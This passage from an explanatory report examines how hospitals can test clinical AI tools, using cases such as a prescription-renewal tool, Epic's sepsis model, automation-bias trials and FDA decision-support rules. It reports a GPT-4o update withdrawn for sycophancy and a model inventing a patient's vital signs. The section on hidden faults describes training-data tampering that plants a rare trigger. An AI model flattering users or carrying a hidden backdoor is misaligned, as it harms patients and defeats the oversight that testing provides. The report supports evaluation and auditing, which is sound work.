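The scoring also exaggerated the gap. A program counted an answer as a detection if it contained a listed phrase, such as "call 911" or "same day", so it could overlook an answer that said "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a similar problem on four vignettes, where the rate at which models appeared to recommend too little care ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on the answer format. Every such "miss" in free text was a recommendation to seek care the same day.

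It is also unclear what the probe detected. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so the wording of the messages may have been enough to identify the hazards. The physician-written half also contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases, so a probe that only recognised which half a message came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues don't report separate probe results for the two halves, so we don't know whether, or how much, the probe relied on this difference.

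### Attempts to correct the answers

Basu and colleagues tried four ways of changing the models' internals to recover the missed hazards. Steerling passes its calculations through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, which researchers can turn up or down. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into features, and turned up the 20 features most associated with hazards. They also calculated the average difference between Qwen's activations for caught and missed hazards, and shifted its activations in that direction at layer 22 or 23. The table gives the main results and one control.

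| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: turn off hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: turn off random concepts (control) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: turn up hazard-related features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: strongest shift at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: strongest shift at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

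Turning off hazard-related concepts worked no better than turning off random ones. The best method corrected 24% of the missed hazards and would raise Qwen's measured sensitivity from 45% to about 56%. The better list of phrases produced a larger gain.

Even the 24% is uncertain, because the researchers calculated the shift from the same hazards they tested it on and ran out of computing time before trying a random shift of equal strength. At half that strength, a random shift did more harm than good, which suggests the direction mattered. Their comparison also leaves out any new false alarms on benign messages.

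The experiment suggests that a model's internals can hold useful information that doesn't reach its answers. It also shows that finding this information doesn't give researchers a reliable way to correct the answers. Both models were small, and either result may differ in larger ones. Basu and colleagues propose using a probe as a separate check that sends doubtful cases to a person. This seems more practical than altering the model, but the probe would be another classifier whose outputs the hospital would have to test.

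### Clinical concepts inside language models

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* that output tests alone are not enough because biases can stay hidden in a model's internals. They want inspection to be as necessary as output testing for any model used as a medical device.

The researchers grouped 8,617 hospital discharge summaries by diagnosis code into 17 broad areas, such as diseases of the digestive system. In all 11 open models they examined, they found patterns of activation that distinguished the areas. The best single features had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.92.

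The researchers then added the pattern for the correct area to a model's activations while it chose an area from a list. The probability of the correct choice rose by 0.1 to 7.8 percentage points, although the confidence intervals for two models included zero. When three of the models wrote diagnoses in their own words, the same technique produced one or two more correct diagnoses per 100 cases.

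This is reasonable evidence that the patterns exist and have some influence on the answers. It is weaker evidence about medical reasoning, because the summaries still included the section that states the discharge diagnosis. The published prompt may also have confused the models, because it pairs several areas with the wrong codes. For example, it gives circulatory diseases the range for respiratory ones.

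None of the experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues shows a fault that output tests missed. Their claim that output tests can miss faults rests on earlier research, which found that a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. The one badly broken model in their study, II-Medical-8B, gave the same letter for about 98% of the summaries and was right only 6.2% of the time, which any output test would have exposed. Inspecting the model showed that its activations still separated the disease areas well, so the fault was probably in how it turned them into an answer. Adding the right pattern raised the probability of a correct answer to 13.5%, which is still far too low for the model to be usable.

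The researchers also asked a senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student to compare answers from one model in 38 cases. The researchers predicted that the raters would prefer the answer the model produced while the relevant pattern was more active. The raters did so in 55.7% of the comparisons where they had a preference, a result that chance could explain. The figure was 76% in the quarter of comparisons with the largest differences in activity, but the planned analysis described in the paper doesn't include that split. The raters found a more obvious danger by reading the answers. When the researchers told the model to act as a specialist, it invented a blood pressure and a temperature for a patient whose conversation contained neither.

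### Explaining a fault that testers have already found

Inspection is more useful when testers know about a fault and want to find its source. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined why models give different advice when they must choose one of four letters instead of replying in free text. Output tests had already shown the difference. On 60 vignettes written as patients might describe their symptoms, the smallest of three models was 17 percentage points more accurate in free text, while a larger one was 10 points less accurate.

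Probes identified emergencies from the activations for the case description equally well in both formats, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 1.00, but did worse on activations from the point where the model chose a letter. The difference between the formats therefore probably arises when the model selects an answer, although Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other differences. A developer who knew this might start by changing the answer format rather than adding more medical training.

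Output tests can sometimes locate a fault too. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to judge a patient's urgency at five points in a simulated conversation with a nurse. Removing the opening exchange, in which the patient states the main complaint, changed the models' agreement with the right answers at every point, while removing later exchanges made almost no difference. The models therefore relied mainly on the complaint and made little use of the vital signs and history that followed.

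The fault was serious. In 50 conversations where models and clinicians could choose when to decide, the best model scored 0.30 on weighted kappa, while three clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94. Srirag and colleagues found the source of the fault by changing the inputs, without examining activations. A hospital could similarly remove one part of a patient's record at a time and see whether the renewal tool's answer changes.

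### Hidden faults and proof of their absence

In principle, inspection is most useful for finding faults that someone has hidden. A person who tampers with training data may be able to make a model misbehave only when it receives a rare signal, so that it scores normally on ordinary benchmarks. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

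The rule of three offers little protection against either. If the signal occurs in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests, a random test of 3,000 records has only a 3% chance of including it. Someone who knows the signal could then send it as often as they liked, so the requests in use would no longer resemble those in the test.

Restricting a tool to a few outputs limits the harm that one answer can do, but not the number of harmful answers. The renewal tool can answer only "renew" or "send to a clinician", so it can't reveal another patient's record or recommend an invented treatment. Ordinary code outside the model can also block some unsafe renewals. But a tampered model could still approve unsafe renewals that the code doesn't cover, or needlessly delay requests from one group of patients.

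The hospital's best defence against answers tuned to the test is to test the tool on the hospital's own recent records and keep them from the vendor. It also needs fresh records for each new version, because a vendor that learns which cases failed can fix those cases and no others.

Inspection may provide evidence that a model lacks a hidden fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier could identify a user's politics from the chatbot's activations, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations. Similarly, if no probe could recover a patient's ethnicity from the renewal tool's activations, the tool would be less likely to discriminate by ethnicity. But a probe can fail because it is too simple, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

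Complete certainty would require understanding everything the model calculates. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that researchers had thoroughly explained models only on simple tasks. The newer sparse autoencoders that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used also failed to reproduce about 14% of the activations in one family of models and 34% in another, and a fault could lie in the missing part.

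Inspection today can therefore help testers search for a suspected fault and partly explain a known one. Neither inspection nor output tests can certify that a model has no faults, but output tests can put an upper bound on how often the tool fails under stated conditions, which is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to allow renewals.

### What training data and documents add

Some important facts, such as whether the developers trained the model on the test cases, are hard or impossible to recover from either the outputs or the weights. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test records were also in the training data, and the renewal tool got all of those right but only 88% of the other 700. Its overall accuracy would be 91.6%, and no one could tell from that score that the expected accuracy for new patients is 88%. Comparing the test records with the training records would reveal the overlap.

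Training records can also show who decided which answers were right. If the renewal tool learned from the decisions of three physicians at one clinic, testers should check whether it has copied that clinic's habits. Records of where each batch of data came from and who could change it would help an auditor investigate possible tampering. Casper and colleagues report that data audits have found serious problems developers overlooked, including child-abuse material in widely used training sets.

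Other documents show how the vendor responded to problems. An internal report might record that an earlier version failed on transplant patients and that the vendor tried to fix it. The hospital could then test the tool heavily on data from such patients and compare the two versions. Cen and Alur add that outputs can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, both of which may matter in deciding who is responsible for an injury.

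A vendor's documents can be incomplete or wrong, and the vendor has an interest in leaving out its failures, so the hospital should use the documents mainly to decide what to test. It can ask where the training data came from, how they were labelled and whether they overlap with the test records. It can also ask for all internal test results, including those for rejected versions, and a diagram of how the tool's parts connect. If the vendor refuses to say whether the test records were in the training data, the hospital should disregard the vendor's accuracy figure and rely on its own.

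## Users, software updates and changing patients

Even a hospital's own accuracy figure covers only the version of the tool it tested, the patients whose records it used, and the way people used the tool during the test. A change in any of these can make the figure wrong without anyone noticing.

### A model that does well alone and badly with users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested three language models alone and then with people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

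The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
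| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking to a participant: mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The participants' own answers were much worse. Whichever model they used, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of answers and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without a language model chose the right action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

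Part of the loss occurred because participants left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Participants also failed to use correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

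Two tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which participants scored below 20% on the scenarios. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

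The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a test of the model alone would not show any such improvement.

The renewal tool avoids most of this problem because it reads a record. But suppose the vendor tried to catch the spironolactone error by adding a question for patients, "Have you started any new medicines?" The hospital would then have to test the tool with real patients, some of whom would forget the specialist's prescription.

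### When a clinician's review is an effective check

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to catch a tool's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, can make that check much weaker than it looks.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

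Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, but only three contained errors in the flawed-advice group. If the errors did harm only in those three cases, scores there fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a real tool. Physicians who rarely saw an error might be even less alert to one.

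Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light is also an AI output, so a hospital using one would have to test how often it showed green for bad advice.

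A reviewer is most useful when she has information the tool lacked, has enough time to use it, and forms her own view before seeing the tool's answer. A physician who opens the full record may notice the spironolactone, which she could not learn from the tool's summary of the blood pressure and potassium results.

The rate at which reviewers agree with the tool is weak evidence of whether they are checking its decisions. In the earlier example, the tool renewed 730 prescriptions, of which 10 were unsafe. A physician who approved all 730 without reading them would be right 98.6% of the time. To test the review, the hospital has to measure how many of the tool's errors reviewers catch. It could add 50 records with known unsafe renewals to the queue and block those renewals from reaching the pharmacy. If reviewers caught 40, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval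 from 67% to 89%. At that rate, about 2 of the 10 unsafe renewals would still get through.

The hospital should also count how often reviewers overturn correct answers. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists using AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. A hospital therefore needs results for the tool alone, clinicians alone and the two together to measure what the review adds.

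### Models that change without the vendor changing anything

Many vendors' tools send each request to a language model run by another company. If the tool requests the model by a general name, that company can put a new version behind the same name. It can also change its safety filters or the hidden instructions it adds to each request. Any of these changes may alter the tool's answers, even though the tool's own code stays the same.

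Konrad and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a released update to GPT-4o after the model became sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. A similar change in a clinical tool could make it more willing to accept a patient's claim that a dose is safe.

The safest arrangement is for the vendor to keep a copy of the weights and run the model itself. Otherwise, it should request a specific dated version and get a contract that requires notice before the provider changes or retires it. The vendor also needs to keep everything else that affects the answer unchanged, including the prompt, the cut-offs, the list of approved drugs and any documents the model searches. The tool should record the version of each part with every output so the hospital can identify which patients a faulty version affected.

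The hospital can check for unannounced changes by rerunning a stored set of records every day. If an update altered the answers to 5% of records, rerunning 50 stored records would have a 92% chance of revealing at least one changed answer (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Some models give different answers to the same input, so the hospital first needs to know how many differences to expect when the model hasn't changed.

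For a planned update, testers should compare the old and new versions record by record. Suppose the old version got 910 of 1,000 stored records right and the new one gets 915. The new version may have corrected 35 errors and made 30 new ones, and a physician needs to look at those 30. Over time, though, the stored records become less representative of current patients, and the vendor may end up fitting the tool to those records.

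The hospital and vendor should agree in advance on how much testing each kind of change requires. The FDA can also approve a maker's plan for certain changes before they happen. A reasonable agreement for the renewal tool might look like this:

| Change | Testing before use |
|---|---|
| New colours or layout on the clinician's screen | A check that clinicians still notice the warnings |
| A new potassium limit in ordinary code | Tests around the limit, then the stored records |
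| A reworded prompt | The stored records, plus threshold, metamorphic and stress tests |
| A new or retrained model | Full revalidation on fresh records |
| A new drug, a new patient group or the removal of clinician review | Full validation for the new intended use |

A reworded prompt may need full revalidation too. In the study of consultation notes described earlier, changing only the prompt greatly altered the number of major errors. The agreement could therefore treat any change as a new model if it causes more than a set number of new unsafe renewals, such as three, among the stored records.

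### The Epic sepsis model

A tool's performance can also change when the patients change, even if the software stays the same. In 2018 the electronic health records company Epic released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Epic had stated an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, but the researchers measured 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model's sensitivity was 33% and that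 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At those rates, 1,000 hospital stays would include about 70 cases of sepsis. The model would catch 23, miss 47 and raise false alarms for about 170 other patients.

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection.

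Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

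In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system can train further on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four systems, all of which had done this extra training (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but results still differed between sites.

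| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

With Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Michigan's sensitivity of 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, when Epic considers the score unreliable. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 42%.

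Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. They kept the version fixed and compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis, which gave AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The choice of patients changed the AUROC even more. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUROC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits were by emergency patients who went home. Few of them had sepsis, and including these easier cases raised the overall AUROC.

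### Monitoring after release

Patients and practices keep changing, so a hospital has to keep testing a tool after it starts using it. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for such testing. They propose two kinds of statistical test for predictive models.

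One kind of check compares the inputs before and after release. The hospital can run it immediately because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. It might show, for example, that the share of renewal requests from patients over 80 has doubled. That is a reason to check the tool's accuracy, but not evidence that accuracy has fallen. The comparison would also miss the effect of a new guideline that lowered the safe potassium limit, because the right answers would change while the records looked the same.

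The other kind compares performance. If *M*₀ is the tool's performance before release, *M*₁ its performance now and τ the largest acceptable drop, the hospital raises an alarm when the data show convincingly that:

*M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ

Suppose the renewal tool caught 190 of 200 unsafe requests before release (95%) and catches 176 of 200 a year later (88%). The hospital will accept a drop of up to 5 points. The observed drop is 7 points, but its standard error is about 2.8, so the hospital can't be confident that the true drop exceeds 5. If the percentages stayed the same, it would need more than 1,000 unsafe requests from each period to reach that conclusion.

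Like an audit that assumes a tool is safe, this test will seldom raise an alarm when the hospital has little data. For a tool that acts alone, the hospital could reverse that assumption and require evidence that the drop is smaller than 5 points. A score of 176 out of 200 would then fail. Frequent testing can produce too many false alarms, because they add up over repeated tests as they do over many strata. If the hospital tests monthly, it needs a method that controls the total risk of a false alarm over the year.

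The plan should also specify what happens after an alarm. *SMART*, a proposal for documenting clinical AI, gives an example with quarterly reviews in which an AUROC below 0.72, or a shift of more than 10% in the condition's prevalence, triggers revalidation.

### Right answers that arrive late, or never

Performance tests compare a tool's outputs with correct answers, which can be slow or expensive to get, or unavailable. When the renewal tool refers a request, a physician reviews it and the hospital learns whether the referral was necessary. Nobody reviews the requests the tool renews, so the hospital would not learn about unsafe renewals unless physicians also reviewed a random sample of renewals.

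Sepsis research has a similar gap. The definition Wong and colleagues used in 2026 counts only patients who had cultures taken and received antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both missed a case, and the patient never received treatment, the study counted that patient as not having sepsis.

Successful treatment can also make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of those deteriorations, only 20 patients deteriorate, and the model appears to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. Simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) show that the more harm a model helps to prevent, the worse it appears to perform. A hospital might therefore replace a good model.

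The hospital could hide the model's output for some patients at random and track their outcomes, but this becomes hard to justify once clinicians depend on the model. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the model prevented and add them back. In the example, the model prevented 20 bad outcomes among the 100 flagged patients, and adding them back restores the figure to 40%. The correction worked well in their simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and no test can confirm that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. The correction also assumes one prediction per patient or hospital stay, while Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

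The renewal tool largely avoids this problem if physicians judge each decision from the record as it stood at the time, because whether a renewal was safe on that evidence doesn't depend on what happened to the patient later.

### When accuracy is enough and when a trial is needed

A correct output improves care only if it leads someone to do something useful they would not otherwise have done. A sepsis alert helps if it arrives before the doctor suspects sepsis, the doctor acts on it, and earlier treatment benefits that patient. In the 2026 study of four hospital systems, correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. But staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours, and might start ignoring them. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

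Accuracy can be enough when the tool takes over a step that already benefits patients and everything after that step stays the same. If doctors already treat a rhythm disorder based on a technician's ECG reading, a tool that reads the same recordings at least as accurately should benefit patients at least as much. The hospital still has to confirm that the tool's errors are no more harmful than the technician's and that staff act on its results in the same way.

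A trial of patient outcomes is needed when that chain is uncertain. The tool may find milder cases for which treatment has no proven benefit, as a more sensitive ECG reader might, or its value may depend on how clinicians respond to alerts. It may also change who gets treated, as the pneumonia model could have done by sending asthmatic patients home. The RECTIFIER trial, for example, counted the patients found and enrolled, which was the result its tool was meant to improve.

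Such a trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in hospital admissions from 1% to 0.8% of patients. For the renewal tool, physicians can establish whether the renewals are safe by judging each decision, but those judgements cannot show what happens if patients stop seeing a doctor because renewals are automatic, and nobody measures their blood pressure any more. The hospital could study that with a smaller trial comparing blood pressure and days without medicine between patients who used the tool and patients who renewed in the usual way.

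## What regulators and technical standards require

Doctors and regulators accepted medical devices on input-output evidence long before they had to judge AI tools. An automatic blood-pressure monitor inflates a cuff, records the small pressure waves each heartbeat makes in it, and uses them to calculate the systolic and diastolic pressures (the higher and lower figures in a reading). Each maker keeps its formula secret. *Automated ‘oscillometric’ blood pressure measuring devices* describes many thousands of different monitors from hundreds of companies, and adds that much of the research behind today's treatment thresholds used such devices. A monitor earns a recommendation for clinical use by passing an accuracy test that compares its readings with those taken by a person using a stethoscope.

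### How ISO 81060-2 tests a blood-pressure monitor

The test follows ISO 81060-2, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Recommendations and Practical Guidance for Performing and Reporting Validation Studies* (Stergiou, Palatini and colleagues) explains how to carry it out. Two trained observers listen through a shared stethoscope, without seeing each other's readings or the monitor's, and the average of their two readings is the reference reading. They take four reference readings, alternating with three from the monitor on the same arm. Because blood pressure changes from minute to minute, testers compare each monitor reading with the average of the reference readings just before and after it. If the observers' readings differ by more than 4 mmHg, the testers discard the comparison and make another.

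A study of the general population needs at least 85 people over the age of 12, which gives 255 comparisons. At least 30% of participants must be men and at least 30% women. At least 5% of the systolic reference readings must be 160 mmHg or higher, and at least 5% must be 100 mmHg or lower. The study must also meet quotas for a range of arm sizes.

The monitor must meet two criteria for systolic pressure and the same two for diastolic. First, over the 255 comparisons, the average error must be no more than 5 mmHg in either direction, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the errors spread, must be no more than 8 mmHg. Second, testers average each person's three errors, and the standard deviation of those 85 averages must not exceed a limit that depends on the monitor's average error. The limit is 6.95 mmHg when the average error is zero and falls to 4.79 mmHg when it is 5 mmHg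 in either direction.

If the errors follow a bell curve, a monitor that just meets any limit in the second criterion has an average error of 10 mmHg or less for about 85% of people. A monitor can therefore pass even if its average error is more than 10 mmHg for about one person in seven. Such errors may be acceptable in a survey of a town's blood pressure, but they could change an individual patient's treatment.

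Later studies show the effect. In *Reliability and device objectivity in oscillatory blood pressure measurement*, two validated monitors gave average systolic readings 11–13 mmHg apart. If both had stayed within the limit of 5 mmHg average error, their averages could have differed by at most 10, so at least one must have exceeded the limit on these people. *Accuracy Assessment of a Wrist-Worn Oscillometric Blood Pressure Device* describes a monitor that met the standard in young children, although its systolic errors typically ranged from 16 mmHg too low to 7 too high. It underestimated most when the child's pressure was high, which is when accuracy matters most in screening.

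The standard also limits what a pass covers. A monitor that has passed in the general population needs a further study of 45 women before its maker can claim that it is accurate in pregnancy. There is no standard test for people with atrial fibrillation because specialists have not agreed on a reference measurement. Testers also exclude people whose blood pressure varies too much during the session. In *Validation of the RBP‐9000c Oscillometric Blood Pressure Monitor in the General Population*, researchers recruited 105 people and analysed 85. The monitor passed, with average errors of 2.4 mmHg (systolic) and 3.3 mmHg (diastolic).

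According to *History and evolution of blood pressure measurement*, US law doesn't require this kind of validation before a company sells a blood pressure monitor, and manufacturers don't have to tell anyone when they change the algorithm. A monitor on sale may therefore run different software from the one that passed. *Current status of the use of validated home blood pressure monitoring devices* reports that only 51.5% of Korean patients who measured their blood pressure at home were using a validated model. ISO's *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers* (2024) states that the 2018 edition of the standard remains in force with amendments, the latest from March 2024, and that a replacement is in draft.

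### Pulse oximeters and dark skin

A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Researchers test one by giving healthy volunteers air with less oxygen than usual and comparing the device's readings with blood samples. FDA guidance from 2013 recommends at least ten volunteers and 200 comparisons. It also recommends that at least two volunteers, or 15% of the group if that is more, have dark skin. Under the guidance, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) should be no more than 3 percentage points for most fingertip devices. The international standard, ISO 80601-2-61, allowed up to 4 percentage points.

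The limit applies to all the volunteers' readings combined. Suppose the error is 2 points for eight volunteers with light skin and 5 points for two with dark skin. The overall error is √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 5²), or about 2.9, so the device passes.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. When the oximeter showed 92–96%, which looks fairly safe, the true oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the comparisons for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. Race is only a rough guide to skin colour, but a gap this large means doctors were missing dangerously low oxygen far more often in Black patients than in White patients.

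Engineers understood how oximeters work, but that did not prevent the fault. Their knowledge was still useful, because anyone who knows that skin pigment absorbs light has a reason to test people with dark skin separately. Only the comparison with blood samples could show how large the error was.

The FDA has since issued a safety warning in 2021, helped fund two hospital studies in 2022, and consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024, according to its *Pulse Oximeters* page. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, would raise the recommended number of participants to at least 150, at least a quarter of them with dark skin. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Pulse Oximeters* that the agency also wants labels to state the devices' limitations clearly.

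Van Alstin, in *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters*, expected the final guidance before the end of 2025. In June 2026 the FDA still described it as a draft, so the 2013 guidance remains in place. The agency's device centre left the topic off both of its priority lists for fiscal year 2026, and it appears only as "under construction" in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

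### When decision-support software counts as a device

For software that advises clinicians, US law makes a clinician's ability to check the advice part of the legal test. Software with a medical purpose is generally a device, but in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support functions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final, non-binding guidance on that exclusion. In the text transcribed as Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a function falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

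1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a potassium result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

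The first criterion alone decides many cases. Software that analyzes ECGs or retinal photographs is a device, even if its maker can explain the results well. Software that advises patients fails the third criterion.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers state the intended use and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also show the relevant facts about each patient, including any missing or unexpected values. A maker can provide most of this without examining the model's internals. But one of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, shows that a summary of test results is not enough. The tool was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, yet the FDA would treat it as a device because clinicians can't see which inputs it used, whether the developers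 tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the suggestions. If the model is opaque, the maker might be able to identify those variables only through a post hoc explanation, and the FDA doesn't recommend any way to check that such an explanation matches what the model did.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, also fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA previously discussed this limit under the third criterion and still hasn't defined "time-critical". In the FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can escape regulation, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours can't.

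When a tool fails a criterion, the FDA regulates it as "device" decision support rather than banning it, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The maker may then have to give the agency evidence that the tool is safe and effective. The eye-screening system IDx-DR reached the market this way.

The fourth criterion can also work against patients. If a maker gives clinicians enough information to check the software's advice, the software can avoid FDA review, and then the agency never examines how often the advice is right. This is safe only if clinicians check the advice. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, trained physicians with plenty of time still did worse when the advice was wrong.

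As described so far, the renewal tool would probably be a device, because no professional reviews its renewals. A state can waive its own rules, as Utah did for its pilot, but it can't change the federal definition of a device. A simpler product might be exempt from regulation. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a function that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug.

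### The IMDRF's three parts of clinical evaluation

Once a tool counts as a medical device, its maker needs to know what evidence to collect. *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation* (2017), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), divides clinical evaluation into three parts. The FDA's 2026 guidance lists the document among its related policies.

| Part | Question | For the renewal tool |
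|---|---|---|
| Clinical association | Does the output have an established link to the patient's condition? | Do potassium, kidney function and blood pressure bear on whether the drug is safe to continue? |
| Analytical validation | Does the software process its inputs correctly and reliably? | Does it find the latest potassium result and compare it with the right limit? |
| Clinical validation | Does the output achieve the intended purpose in the intended patients? | Are its renewals safe for the hospital's patients? |

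A tool can pass one part and fail another. The classifier said to recognise criminals from their faces would fail on association, despite its reported accuracy. A tool can also pass analytical validation but fail clinical validation, just as it can meet its specification and still be unsuitable for its purpose.

The maker can answer all three questions without explaining the model's weights. The first still requires the maker to justify the link between the output and the disease. Published research or clinical guidelines can often supply that justification, but if they don't, the maker may need a new study.

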